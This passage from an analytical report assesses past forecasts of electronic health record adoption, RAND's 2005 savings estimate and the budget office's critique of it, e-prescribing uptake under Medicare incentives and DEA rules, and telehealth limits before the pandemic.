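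The law mostly fails to explain the errors in the forecasts for doctors. Removing the largest effect that Mennemeyer and colleagues found reduces the 2006 forecast's error for 2014 from 15 percentage points to 8, and the 2009 revision's from 30 to 23. For the law to explain all of the 2009 revision's error, its true effect would have to be more than four times that estimate.

The federal survey gives another reason to doubt the excuse. Extending its 2005 to 2007 growth rate gives a forecast of 78% for use of any EHR in 2014, five points below the actual figure. Two survey results are a weak basis for a seven-year forecast, and nobody could have been sure in 2009 that the rate would hold. But a forecaster using a consistent definition would have come much closer than the 2009 revision did, without knowing about the HITECH Act's subsidies.

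## RAND's 2005 forecast of adoption and savings

In 2005 RAND published estimates of how widely electronic records would spread in American health care and how much money they could save. The two estimates need to be judged separately, because a hospital can use electronic records every day without saving money. Adoption came fairly close to the path RAND assumed, but there is little evidence of the savings.

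### Borrowing an older technology's curve

Anthony Bower, a RAND economist, supplied the adoption path. Bower distrusted extrapolation from early data, so he looked for an older technology that resembled electronic records and borrowed its curve. His main candidates came from a 2002 study by Teng, Grover and Guttler, who asked 900 American companies when they had adopted each of 19 information technologies, including mainframes, e-mail and spreadsheets. They fitted a version of the Bass model to the 318 replies:

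dN/dt = (a + bN)(m − N)

Here N is the share of all companies that have adopted, a and b correspond to p and q, and m is the ceiling. The ceiling has a large effect on the forecast. If 20% of hospitals have a record system, a is zero and b is 0.25, adoption reaches 91% in 15 years with a ceiling of 100%. With a ceiling of 80% it reaches only 70%, because a lower ceiling also slows growth.

The estimates of *a* were close to zero for almost every technology, so Teng and colleagues grouped the 19 by *b* and *m* alone. Technologies tended to reach a high ceiling if they had clear advantages, appealed to many kinds of user, fitted existing work and were simple. They spread quickly if they were devices rather than whole systems, and if their value depended little on other people having them.

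Bower judged that electronic records had large advantages for most doctors but were complex and fitted only moderately well with existing work. They were also systems that became more useful to a hospital when its neighbours had them. He therefore expected adoption to grow slowly to a moderate-to-high ceiling. Four technologies in the matching group seemed worth comparing. He thought mainframes and minicomputers were too old and programming languages too different, so he chose large-scale relational databases, which store linked data. Like electronic records, they were complex and held a lot of information.

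Readers can see and dispute each step of this method, but its last step is weak because it relied on a technical resemblance. A company that installs a database keeps the savings, while much of the saving from a doctor's record system goes to the insurer. Bower's criteria cover this difference only indirectly, under the technology's advantages to its user.

He also questioned the common complaint that health care was slow to adopt computers. The median adoption period in the histories he collected was 25 years, and he concluded that the adoption of electronic records seemed slower than innovators had hoped but not slow by historical standards. He doubted that every provider would adopt them without government intervention.

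### The adoption path against the outcome

*Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care*, a September 2005 savings study by Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, used Bower's work and assumed that adoption would reach 90% over the fifteen years from 2004 to 2018. It started from 15–20% of doctors' offices and 20–25% of hospitals, including those that had signed a contract but not yet installed a system. The 90% was a modelling assumption, but Hillestad also presented it as a rough expectation when he told the Senate in 2008 that reaching it might take 10 to 15 years.

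Fitting a Bass curve with p at zero to a rise from the middle of those starting ranges to 90% in 15 years gives a q of about 0.25 for doctors and 0.23 for hospitals. Both are well above the 0.165 that reproduces Ford and colleagues' 2006 forecast, so RAND's path was more optimistic. The curves reach 72% for doctors and 74% for hospitals after ten years. The table compares these reconstructed curves with the survey figures.

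| Measure | Actual, 2014 | Error of the reconstructed path | Actual, 2018–2019 | Error of the 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, basic EHR | 76% | −2 | 98% | −8 |
| Hospitals, certified EHR | 99% | −25 | about 99% | −9 |
| Doctors, any EHR | 83% | −11 | about 90% | close to zero |
| Doctors, certified EHR | 74% | −2 | 72% to 78% | +12 to +18 |

Scoring the forecast against 2020, fifteen years after publication, would hardly change the last column. The timing errors are larger. Counting only certified systems, hospitals reached 90% by 2012, at least six years early, while doctors did so around 2024, four to six years late. Certified systems probably match RAND's definition most closely, since it included decision support and a shared data store as well as the record itself. Counting contracts as adoption makes RAND's figures look somewhat too high compared with surveys of what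 doctors use.

Bower estimated how electronic records would spread if policy did not change, but the HITECH Act changed it. The two hospital studies of the law imply that between 73% and 94% of hospitals would have had electronic records in 2019 without it, so RAND's 90% could have been anywhere from 17 points too high to 4 points too low. The law had a smaller measured effect on doctors. RAND's forecast was a reasonable guide to adoption, and for 2014 it was much closer than the Bass forecast for small practices that Ford and his co-authors revised in 2009.

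### How RAND reached $77 billion

Hillestad and colleagues searched the literature for measured effects of record systems, such as fewer repeated tests or nurses spending less time on paperwork. They scaled each effect up to the country's hospitals and practices according to the kind of organisation that had reported it. They then ran many simulations of adoption over ten or fifteen years, drawing the size of each effect from a range based on the published results, and reported the average.

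At 90% adoption, in year 15, the efficiency savings came to $77.4 billion a year.

| Source of saving | Billions of dollars a year at 90% adoption |
|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | 34.7 |
| Nurses' administrative time | 13.7 |
| Drugs prescribed outside hospital | 11.0 |
| Less typing of dictated notes, fetching of charts and hospital record-keeping | 5.6 |
| Everything else, including tests and scans | 12.4 |

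Avoiding harm from drugs added about $1 billion a year in hospitals and $3.5 billion in doctors' practices, bringing the headline estimate of savings to more than $81 billion. Preventing and managing chronic disease might add $40 billion, based on patient participation rates that RAND's researchers considered plausible.

Only the savings in the fourth row, 7% of the efficiency total, follow fairly directly from getting rid of paper. The rest require people to work differently. If patients go home a day earlier but the hospital keeps the same beds and nurses, it has freed some capacity but spent almost as much. Hillestad and colleagues acknowledged that the savings would require changes in process and, in some cases, cuts in resources.

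The RAND researchers' most consequential choice was to treat negative results and results of no effect as probable signs of poor or unfinished implementation. Suppose five hospitals install the same system. Nursing costs fall by 9%, 6% and 3% at three of them, stay the same at the fourth and rise by 3% at the fifth. The average saving is 3% across all five hospitals but 6% across the first three, so leaving out the other two doubles the estimate.

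This choice makes sense if the question is what good implementation could achieve. Using it to predict what a country will save means assuming that every hospital can do what the successful ones did. RAND cited one study which found that order entry had increased medication errors, and assumed that a carefully redesigned process would avoid this. But Leapfrog's tests showed that order entry systems still missed many errors in 2014.

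Other choices lowered the estimate. Hillestad and colleagues left out savings on billing, malpractice and long-term care, and reported average results rather than the upper end of the range. They required more than one source of evidence for each benefit they counted.

### From "could" to "would"

The 2005 paper defined "potential" to mean that providers had widely adopted connected systems and used them effectively. Its savings figures were "not predictions of what will happen" but estimates of what could happen if care also changed.

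Summaries of the forecast dropped much of this caution. RAND's own research brief, *Health Information Technology* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005), kept the conditions but changed "could" to "would", beginning with the finding that properly implemented and widely adopted systems "would save money". *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (Nextgov, 2005) reported that at 90% adoption, efficiency gains would exceed $77 billion a year "in the next 15 years". A reader could take that as $77 billion in each of those years, or about $1.2 trillion in total. RAND's cumulative figure was $627.5 billion, because it expected savings to build up slowly and average $42 billion a year.

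Even RAND staff later called the 2005 estimates predictions. Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, quoted the passage distinguishing potential savings from predictions, with emphasis added, but then concluded that their colleagues' "predictions" had not yet come to pass. They also credited the 2005 paper with energising federal efforts to promote electronic records, so it mattered how people read the savings figure.

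### The budget office's objections

The Congressional Budget Office challenged the figure in May 2008. In *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, Hagen and Richmond (2008) wrote that RAND had used only studies with positive results, which "clearly biases" an estimate of the actual effect on spending. They also objected that RAND measured savings against the 2004 level of adoption, although electronic records would keep spreading without a new law.

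The savings a legislator can credit to a law depend heavily on the baseline. The curve that reproduces Ford and colleagues' 2006 forecast reaches 76% adoption without new policy when extended to 2018. If that held for all providers, a law that raised adoption to 90% would be responsible for 14 of the 70 percentage points gained since 2004. If savings rise in proportion to adoption, about $15 billion of the $77 billion in annual savings would be due to the law.

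RAND had not necessarily made an error, since it set out to estimate the value of widespread use. CBO noted that a different RAND study did compare a subsidy with continued adoption, much as CBO would. Hillestad gave the Senate an estimate of this kind, in which paying doctors $1.50 per patient visit for three years would cost about $2 billion and produce about $16 billion in benefits over 15 years. That estimate still relied on the same potential savings.

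Hagen and Richmond also argued that not every provider would gain financially from the technology. At Kaiser Permanente, where the health plan and hospitals are jointly owned and the doctors work for the organisation, replacing an unnecessary office visit with an e-mail saves the organisation money, whereas a doctor in an ordinary practice loses the fee for that visit. Doctors who run diagnostic tests in the office also lose income when better records prevent duplicates. The organisations with the best evidence of savings were therefore unlike most of the practices to which RAND extended the results.

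RAND's researchers replied in *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs* that their estimate was conservative because it left out many benefits. They invited the budget office to change any assumption and rerun their published models. They said they had left out only "a few cases of negative effects", mainly errors, and had assumed that systems causing them would not spread. This only partly answers the objection, because the 2005 paper had also left out findings of no effect.

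RAND had a better defence in the large margin between projected savings and costs. In *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*, Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005) estimated that savings would exceed costs by a factor of five, so electronic medical records would be worth buying even if most of the savings never appeared. RAND's Alliance for Health Policy (2005) briefing slides put the total cost at $120.6 billion over 15 years, so the country would break even with 19% of the projected savings. This is a strong argument for investment if the true effect is positive but small, but not if the average effect across successes and failures is close to zero.

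According to Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs* (2008), the budget office's director, Peter Orszag, said adoption could happen "really fast" if Congress required doctors paid by Medicare to use the technology. He expected savings only if other parts of health care changed as well. Hillestad himself became more guarded. In *Increase Health Information Technology Adoption and Connectivity* (2009), he described the effect of wider adoption on health spending as uncertain.

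### What happened to the savings

Surveys can measure adoption but not savings. Kellermann and Jones pointed out that health spending grew from $2 trillion in 2005 to $2.8 trillion in 2013, but this is weak evidence against RAND's forecast. For 2013, year 10 on its path, RAND's model projected savings of $59 billion, about 2% of that year's spending. Spending could have risen by the same $800 billion even if all those savings had materialised, because it would have risen slightly more without them.

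Their other evidence is more informative. They judged that quality and efficiency had improved only marginally, if at all, and that research on the technology's effectiveness was mixed. They blamed the weak results on slow adoption, software that clinicians found hard to use, and health systems that had not changed how they worked. Most of the software could not exchange data with competing products, and most doctors still earned a fee for each service, so they had little reason to provide fewer.

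Slow adoption soon stopped being a good explanation for why savings fell short of the forecast. Kellermann and Jones cited data showing that 27% of hospitals had at least a basic electronic health record, but nearly all had one by 2018. Installing more software could not fix the remaining problems.

The California Health Care Foundation's *What's Ahead for EHRs* (2017) describes how adoption could benefit the buyer without saving money overall. Doctors can bill more for a visit if their notes document more work, so vendors concentrated on automating that documentation and focused less on helping clinicians work efficiently. The systems tended to pay for themselves fairly quickly. If fuller notes let a doctor charge $15 more for each of 3,000 visits a year, the extra $45,000 would cover most of the $54,000 that CMS estimated a system cost to adopt. But insurers would pay that $45,000, and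 RAND's model had them receiving most of the savings.

Kellermann and Jones defended the 2005 analysis. They attributed the disappointing results to the design, implementation and use of the technology, and expected the benefits to appear once the original conditions held. They may be right, but RAND used the same reasoning in 2005 to exclude unsuccessful studies from its estimate. If every failure to save money counts as poor implementation, no outcome can show that the estimate was too high. It seems fairest to call the $77 billion figure untested as an estimate of savings under those conditions and badly wrong as a forecast of ordinary practice, although the size of that error is unknown.

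Bower had warned that adoption might not bring savings. He wrote that productivity gains might take a decade or more to appear, and that hotels and retail banks had invested in computers without seeing such gains. More than half of hotel staff were maids and janitors, whose work computers barely affected, and he noted that hospitals have a lot in common with hotels.

### Who paid for the study

Hillestad and colleagues disclosed that Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox sponsored the project and that an independent steering committee guided it. The library record for Bower's full report lists the same five companies. Cerner sold record systems and published Bower's summary of his findings in its company magazine. Several of the sponsors stood to gain if hospitals and governments believed that electronic records would save a lot of money.

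RAND's funding is a good reason to examine the savings figure closely, but it can't show that the figure is wrong. RAND openly described its decision to discount unsuccessful studies, which would bias the estimate regardless of who paid for the work. The budget office said it was not criticising the study for its funding. Hagen and Richmond also cite a separate estimate from the Center for Information Technology Leadership, which put potential net savings at about $80 billion a year. Agreement between two optimistic studies isn't strong evidence that either was right, but it makes it less likely that sponsorship alone explains RAND's figure.

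Simple bias explains the adoption estimate even less well. Bower told his sponsors that their product would probably spread slowly and might never reach everyone. A vendor might prefer to tell investors the opposite, but a slow forecast also supports the case for a subsidy. RAND forecast a faster rise to 90% adoption than Bower's general description suggests, but its forecast turned out too low for hospitals and, depending on the measure, about right or too high for doctors.

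The sponsors may have influenced RAND's choice of question more than its answer. A company that sells record systems has an obvious interest in how much the country could save if everyone used them well, and much less interest in how often hospitals use them badly. RAND estimated the potential savings, with published methods and stated conditions, but Congress then had to make a decision that depended on how often hospitals would use the systems badly.

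## Forecasts of electronic prescribing

RAND's savings model included $11 billion a year from drugs prescribed outside hospital. Those savings require software that shows doctors prices and risks while they choose a drug, as electronic prescribing does. *Electronic Prescribing* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the steps. When the doctor opens the patient's record, the software requests the patient's drug coverage and a list of medicines already dispensed. The doctor picks a drug and dose, and the software checks the order against the patient's allergies and other medicines. The doctor then authorises the order, and it goes to the pharmacy's computer.

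The largest network for electronic prescriptions is Surescripts, which the pharmacy industry founded in 2001. Maxson and colleagues (2010) reported in *Using Electronic Prescribing Transaction Data to Estimate Electronic Health Record Adoption* that it handled 95% of American electronic prescriptions.

Electronic prescribing works only if doctors, pharmacies and drug insurers all join. A doctor gains little from sending orders to a pharmacy that cannot receive them, and a pharmacy has no reason to pay for a connection if no local doctor uses it. *Electronic Prescribing* (2008), a report by eHealth Initiative, a coalition of health care organisations, found that about 73% of independent pharmacies were not connected, although most had suitable software. Practices whose patients used those pharmacies had to keep using paper and fax for those patients' prescriptions.

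As with electronic records, the costs and savings went to different groups. CMS, the Medicare agency, cited a first-year cost of roughly $3,000 per doctor in its rule on electronic prescribing (Federal Register, 2005). Most commenters on the financial effects thought that insurers and the companies managing their drug benefits would gain the most. In one trial, an insurer saved an average of $29.91 per prescription when the software warned a doctor that a drug was not on the insurer's preferred list.

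### Calls to end paper prescriptions

In 2000 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a group that works to prevent drug errors, called for an end to handwritten prescriptions by 2003. *Institute seeks elimination of hand-written prescriptions* (2000) reported the institute's estimate that fewer than 5% of doctors were prescribing electronically. The institute's president called a complete change in three years a bold goal, according to Relias Media's *ISMP calls for elimination of written prescriptions*. The 2003 date was a target, but the institute suggested it was achievable because wireless handheld devices could overcome doctors' dislike of computers, the lack of convenient software and the fear of high costs.

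New companies were certainly offering products. Drug Topics' *Washington board joins offering error remedies* reported that Washington State had seen very few electronic prescribing systems in 1999, but that upwards of 20 companies had since asked its pharmacy board for approval. A state group there wanted to eliminate handwritten prescriptions by 2005. The number of companies selling a product says little about how many doctors will buy it, though. Estimates collected by CMS in 2005 put use at between 5% and 18% of prescribers, so the 2003 target fell at least 82 percentage points short. (A printed prescription isn't handwritten, so the true gap may have been somewhat smaller.)

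In July 2006, the Institute of Medicine set the next target, recommending that all prescriptions be electronic by 2010. This target can be properly compared with actual adoption using the network's own counts.

| End of year | Office-based prescribers sending electronically | Eligible prescriptions sent electronically | Community pharmacies connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 3% | – | – |
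| 2007 | 6% | 2% | – |
| 2008 | 12% | 6.6% | 76% |
| 2009 | 25% | 18% | 85% |
| 2010 | 34% | 25% | 91% |

The figures for 2009 and 2010 come from Surescripts' *18 Percent of Prescriptions Now Being Sent Electronically* (2010) and *One in Four Prescriptions Is Now an E-Prescription* (2011). Claims Journal (2009) gives the prescriber shares for 2007 and 2008. The 2006 share is the 16,000 prescribers counted in Surescripts' *Nation Passed 100,000 Prescriber Mark in First Quarter of 2009* (2009) divided by the 604,000 office-based doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants that Surescripts used as its base.

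Electronic prescribing fell 75 percentage points short of the Institute of Medicine's target, which was for the share of prescriptions. The shortfall would be 66 points if measured by the share of prescribers and 9 points if measured by the share of pharmacies.

The share of prescribers using electronic prescribing is higher than the share of prescriptions sent electronically because a doctor counts as a user even if most of their orders still go out on paper. If users wrote as many prescriptions as non-users, they sent about a third of their eligible orders electronically in 2007, just over half in 2008 and nearly three-quarters in 2010. A forecaster who expected 34% of prescribers to use the system in 2010 and assumed they would use it for every eligible order would have overestimated the electronic share of eligible prescriptions by nine percentage points.

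The 2010 target also had a legal obstacle. Federal rules barred doctors from electronically prescribing controlled drugs, such as opioids and sedatives, which the eHealth Initiative estimated made up 20% of prescriptions. Until the government lifted the ban, these prescriptions would have stayed on paper even if every doctor had adopted the technology.

### What "10 percent annually" meant

Medicare began covering drugs prescribed outside hospital in January 2006. A 2005 rule required insurers offering the new benefit to support electronic prescribing, but let doctors and pharmacies choose whether to use it. CMS staff forecast that the proportion of prescribers using it would rise "by about 10 percent annually over the next 5 years". They said no detailed model existed and they were relying on prevailing expert opinion. They expected publicity, falling costs and financial help from insurers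 to drive the growth.

The sentence can be read two ways. If the share grew by a tenth of its value each year, the starting range of 5–18% would become 8–29% by 2010. If the share rose by ten percentage points a year, the range would become 55–68%.

| Reading of the forecast | Level in 2010 | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 8–29% | 34% | −26 to −5 |
| Ten percentage points a year | 55–68% | 34% | +21 to +34 |

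Most people who commented on the draft rule seem to have read the forecast as a rise of ten percentage points a year. One firm called the estimate reasonable "only with proper incentives or sponsorships", which would be an odd condition to attach to a rise from 5% to 5.5%. On that reading, the forecast was much too high. Part of the error came from the starting range, which combined surveys that used different definitions of electronic prescribing. Starting instead from the network's 3% in 2006, a rise of ten points a year gives 43% in 2010, which is only nine points too high.

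One drug-benefit company told CMS that the agency's forecast was too conservative, but CMS rightly left it unchanged. The company cited a survey in which one in five doctors said they used electronic prescribing and another 42% planned to adopt it in 2005. If all of them had done so, 62% of doctors would have been users by the end of that year. At the end of 2006, Surescripts counted only about 3% of prescribers as users. Some doctors in the survey may have been thinking of software that printed or faxed prescriptions, but a difference in definition can't fully explain an error of nearly 60 percentage points.

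The comments contained better evidence than the survey. A Massachusetts project that paid part of doctors' costs had signed up 2,700 of the 21,000 doctors it targeted, or 13%. When the insurer WellPoint offered doctors a choice between an electronic prescribing system and a desktop practice-management system, 12% of participants chose electronic prescribing. CMS took these results as a sign of what relatively cheap incentives could do, but they look more like a warning, since about seven in eight doctors turned down subsidized equipment. A forecaster using them as a reference class would have expected roughly 12–13% adoption, which was the level at the end of 2008. The same forecast would have been 21 points too low for 2010, after Congress had changed the terms.

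CMS also hedged. Elsewhere in the same rule, staff wrote that they did not know how many prescribers would switch or when.

### The bonus and the penalty

Companies that manage drug benefits wanted Congress to make electronic prescribing compulsory in Medicare. Their trade group, the Pharmaceutical Care Management Association, commissioned a study from the consultancy Gorman Health Group. The study concluded that electronic prescribing could cover nearly 80% of prescriptions by 2017 if the government required it for Medicare drugs and paid doctors to take part (Commonwealth Fund, 2007). *Pharmacy benefit managers push Medicare e-prescribing* (Glendinning, 2007) reports that the study assumed the requirement would start in 2010. The American Medical Association objected to a mandate without funding. Congress never imposed the full requirement, so the forecast is untested.

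In July 2008 Congress passed the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act, which set up yearly bonuses for prescribing electronically, followed by penalties for not doing so. Both were a percentage of what the prescriber charged Medicare.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for electronic prescribers | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | – |
| Penalty for everyone else | – | – | – | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |

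Medicare's bonuses for electronic prescribing were small. GAO reported that a stand-alone prescribing system could cost up to $2,500 a year, and a 2% bonus covered that much only for a doctor who charged Medicare at least $125,000. The median payment for 2009 was about $1,700. About 47,500 prescribers received a payment, or 8% of the roughly 597,000 who had at least one qualifying visit. Another 7% took part but were not paid.

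The tests for the bonus and the penalty were poor measures of how much doctors prescribed electronically. In 2009 prescribers had to add a billing code to at least half of their qualifying visits, and one of the three accepted codes meant that they had a system but wrote no prescription at that visit. For 2010 CMS replaced these with a code for at least one electronic prescription and required 25 such visits in the year. To avoid the 2012 penalty, a doctor needed only ten such visits in the first half of 2011, and could complete them in a week and go back to paper.

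In ACP's *E-prescribing order hits unprepared internists* (2008), a staff member of the American College of Physicians said that members without electronic records saw too little benefit in electronic prescribing. He thought many of them might well still be on paper when the penalties began. He gave no number, so nobody can score his prediction exactly. By 2013, the second year of penalties, about 70% of office-based doctors were prescribing electronically, so his prediction held only for a sizeable minority.

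The number of electronic prescribers rose 39% in the first quarter of 2009, when the Medicare bonus began, compared with an average of about 20% a quarter in 2008. Growth then fell to about 13% a quarter for the rest of the year. This pattern is consistent with the bonus leading people to start a few months earlier than they otherwise would have. Over all of 2009 the number of prescribers roughly doubled, but it had also doubled in 2008 and more than doubled in 2007, before Congress passed the law. Rick Ratliff, a Surescripts executive quoted by CBS News, credited both the bonus and earlier efforts by employers and insurers in states such as Michigan and Massachusetts.

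Doctors also had a good deal of unused software. ACP's *Physicians avoid e-prescribing even if they have access* (2010) describes a 2008 survey in which slightly more than two in five office-based doctors could prescribe electronically, but only 54% of those routinely sent prescriptions to pharmacies that way. Some of the others lacked the feature, but a small payment might be enough to persuade those who had it, since they only had to change a habit.

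### How much the record subsidies added

The HITECH Act's payments for electronic records were much larger than the bonus for electronic prescribing, and doctors could not collect both for the same year. The meaningful-use tests for the larger bonus included electronic prescribing, which tied it to the purchase of a complete record system. Many doctors were already adopting the two together. Maxson and colleagues' figures imply that about seven in ten prescribers who joined the network in 2008 used a full record system.

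A Bass curve with p at zero that passes through the 2006 and 2008 figures has a q of about 0.8. Extended to 2013, it gives 89%, but the actual figure was about 70%. Adoption therefore grew more slowly than its early rate implied, even with two federal programmes paying for it. The payments may still have helped, since the first users were probably the easiest to win over and adoption might have stalled without the money. But it is hard to find an acceleration in the prescribing data that matches the sums Congress spent.

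Just after the HITECH Act passed, the drug-benefit companies commissioned another forecast, this time from the consultancy Visante. Like the Congressional Budget Office, Visante forecast adoption with and without the law. Ferris reported in *E-prescribing savings will offset the $19 billion feds will spend* that more than three-quarters of prescribers would use electronic prescribing by 2014, double the share expected under the 2008 law alone. Reuters' *E-prescribing to soar with new spending* also gave a forecast that about 90% of doctors would use it by 2018.

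Both forecasts that took the law into account were close. About 70% of doctors prescribed electronically in 2013, so the forecast of 75% for 2014 can't have been off by more than a few points. ONC's *A Decade of Data Examined* puts the share of prescribers at 92% in 2020, so the forecast of 90% for 2018 was also about right. Visante's was the most accurate long-range forecast of electronic prescribing, even though its sponsor would profit from faster adoption. Visante had the advantage of knowing what Congress had decided.

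Visante's forecast of roughly 38% adoption in 2014 without the HITECH Act was almost certainly too low. Adoption had already reached 34% at the end of 2010, before the first HITECH payments, so the forecast implied growth of only one point a year after that. Some doctors probably bought systems in 2009 and 2010 because they expected the payments, so adoption without the law would probably have been below 34%. Even so, both Visante and the budget office seem to have overestimated how much doctors depended on the subsidy.

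Shorter-term forecasts by people close to the network did well. The eHealth Initiative's 2008 report forecast at least 85,000 active prescribers by the end of that year, according to Health Imaging's *While e-prescribing grows, obstacles limit widespread adoption*. The actual number was 74,000, an error of about two percentage points in adoption. In October 2009, Surescripts' *Growth in The Nation's E-Prescription Network Expands Access to Prescriptions* projected that the number of prescribers would more than double within the year. It did, though there were already 140,000 users at the time. Drug Topics (2008) reported that 90% or more of pharmacies were expected to be connected within a few years, and the share reached 91% two years later. Pharmacies were easier to forecast because a chain's head office can connect thousands of shops with one decision.

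### Controlled drugs

In 2010 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which regulates the supply of opioids, stimulants and sedatives, changed its rules to let doctors prescribe these drugs electronically. The industry had lobbied hard for the change. The eHealth Initiative complained that practices and pharmacies had to run one process for controlled drugs and another for everything else, and in 2009 Surescripts put a workable DEA rule first on its list of actions the country needed.

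Permission did not lead to quick adoption. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* gives figures up to 2021. NCPDP, which writes the technical standards for pharmacy messages, gives a figure for 2024 in *The Power of Pharmacy Standards* (2025).

| Year | Controlled drugs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.05% | Prescribers with approved software |
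| 2015 | just over 4% | Prescribers with approved software |
| 2017 | about 33% | Office-based doctors who say they use it |
| 2021 | nearly 75% | Office-based doctors who say they use it |
| 2024 | 83.9% | Prescribers with approved software |

Five years after the DEA allowed electronic prescribing of controlled drugs, about one prescriber in 25 could do it, while most doctors were sending other prescriptions electronically every day. The network and most pharmacies were already connected. The main remaining obstacle was the DEA's own conditions.

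The DEA wanted to be able to prove who had signed each prescription for a controlled drug. A doctor first had to prove their identity to a federally approved company or, in a hospital, to its credentialing office. The doctor then received a two-part credential, such as a password and a device that generates one-time codes, and had to use both parts to sign every prescription for a controlled drug. Two people had to take part in giving a doctor signing rights in the software, so that no single employee could create a false prescriber. The software also had to log security events. Its maker had to pay for an outside audit or certification before anyone could use it for controlled drugs, and again at least every two years. Pharmacy software needed the same checks.

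These steps had to happen in order. A doctor willing to buy a code device in 2011 could not use it until the record vendor had passed its audit, and could then send orders only to pharmacies whose software had also passed. Vendors had little reason to hurry while few customers were asking. Ordinary electronic prescribing had also required several parties to move together ten years earlier, but with lower costs for each of them.

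The table uses a network count for 2015 and a survey estimate for 2017, which exaggerates the rise from 4% to 33%. Maxson and colleagues found that survey estimates of doctors who prescribed through a record system were 3.7 times the network's figure for 2007 and 2.1 times its figure for 2008. If the 2017 survey estimate was also twice what a network count would have been, the share rose from 4% to about 17%, still a fourfold increase in two years.

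### Permission, payment and requirement

States began to require electronic prescribing when few controlled-drug prescriptions were sent electronically. New York's requirement, which covered nearly all prescriptions, took effect in March 2016, and many other states followed, often starting with opioids. In 2018 Congress passed a requirement that, starting in January 2021, controlled drugs covered by Medicare's drug benefit be prescribed electronically, but CMS delayed enforcement until 2023.

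The mandates can't explain all of the growth. New York has fewer than a tenth of the country's doctors, so even if every one of them had started because of the law, that would have added less than ten percentage points to the national figure for 2017. A Bass curve with p set to zero and fitted to the 2012 and 2015 figures gives 44% in 2017, so the trend before New York's law could account for the whole rise. Two figures near zero are a very poor basis for a forecast, and the same curve gives over 99% in 2021, about 25 points too high. Still, growth that is slow in percentage points can be fast in relative terms, which makes it easy to give a mandate too much credit.

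The mandates probably mattered more after 2017. By then the doctors who found the system convenient had adopted it, and the rest had a paper routine that worked and were not being paid to give it up. Use rose by about 40 percentage points between 2017 and 2021, when most state requirements started but before Medicare enforced its own. Doctors and vendors evidently prepared for the Medicare rule because they expected it to be enforced.

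The effect of payment is clearest from comparing ordinary drugs with controlled drugs. The HITECH test of sending 40% of eligible prescriptions electronically excluded controlled drugs, so a doctor could collect every payment while still writing opioid prescriptions on paper. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of doctors prescribing ordinary drugs electronically rose from 36% to about 70%. Between 2012 and 2015, with the same doctors, software companies and network, electronic prescribing of controlled drugs rose from almost nothing to 4%. Identity checks and audits also held controlled drugs back, but the comparison suggests that doctors did what they were paid to do and little beyond it.

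A forecaster working in 2010 could have predicted most of this. The DEA rule removed a ban but gave no one a reason to spend money, and it added costs that ordinary prescribing did not have. It was reasonable to forecast very low adoption until somebody paid for it or required it. The date of a requirement was much harder to predict, since it depended largely on how legislators responded to the opioid crisis.

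An accurate forecast required knowing the details of the Medicare rule as well as its date. CMS required prescribers to send 70% of their controlled-drug prescriptions electronically, exempted those who write 100 or fewer a year for patients in the drug benefit, and at first enforced the rule by sending letters. A forecast of 100% adoption in 2021, based on the date in the law, would have been about 25 points too high.

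## Telehealth forecasts before the pandemic

Nearly all electronic prescriptions travelled through one network, so they could be counted. But telehealth ran on separate systems for video calls, phone calls, online forms and home monitors, and nobody added up their use for the whole country. The best count for the years before the pandemic covers only traditional Medicare, in which the government pays clinicians a fee for each service.

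*Updated Medicare FFS Telehealth Trends by Beneficiary Characteristics, Visit Specialty, and State* (Samson, Couture and colleagues, 2023) reported that telehealth made up 860,807 of traditional Medicare's 1.12 billion visits in 2019, or 0.08%. The paper counted every billed service as a visit, including laboratory work and procedures that nobody could do by video, so telehealth's share of ordinary consultations was higher. Even if only a quarter of the services were consultations, the share would be about 0.3%. mHealthIntelligence reports that 239,000 patients had a telehealth service that year. Traditional Medicare had roughly 32 million patients, judging by figures in Healthcare Innovation's *MedPAC Proceeds Cautiously With Post-PHE Telehealth Policy Recommendations*, so fewer than one in a hundred used telehealth.

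### What the law allowed

Medicare's main restriction on telehealth was the patient's location, according to MedPAC (2021), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. With some exceptions, Medicare could pay for telehealth only if the patient was in a rural area and at a clinician's office or an approved health facility, known as an originating site. The visit had to use two-way video, so a telephone call did not count, and KFF's *Medicare and Telehealth* adds that only doctors and certain other practitioners could bill for it. Medicare also covered a limited list of services and, according to MedPAC, paid the lower rate it gives clinicians who work in hospitals and other facilities.

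Before the pandemic, Medicare would not have paid for a patient in a Chicago suburb to have a video call with her doctor from home, both because she lived in an urban area and because she was at home. Even in rural Kansas, she would have had to drive to a clinic to make the call.

Other rules applied no matter who paid. A doctor generally needed a licence in the state where the patient was. The federal Ryan Haight Act of 2008 also required doctors, with narrow exceptions, to examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs over the internet, so a psychiatrist could not normally start a patient at home on a stimulant after only a video call.

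Private insurers could choose to pay for telehealth, but most states did not require them to. Deloitte's *Technology, Media & Telecommunications Predictions 2014* (2014) counted 18 states with laws that did or would require it. Most state Medicaid programmes covered some telehealth, according to MedPAC's *Telehealth services and the Medicare program* (2016), but some restricted the types of service or clinician.

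### Savings forecasts from the 1990s

In 1992 the consultancy Arthur D. Little estimated that telecommunications could save American health care $36 billion a year. *Bringing Health Care Online* (1995), a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, shows how the consultants reached that number. Electronic insurance claims accounted for $6 billion. The other $30 billion would come from electronic patient records, fewer emergency visits, earlier treatment, and home terminals that would reduce patients' conversations with clinicians. The consultants used research and pilot studies where they existed and a panel of their own experts where they did not. They left out the cost of installing the systems and assumed that the legal questions about liability would be settled.

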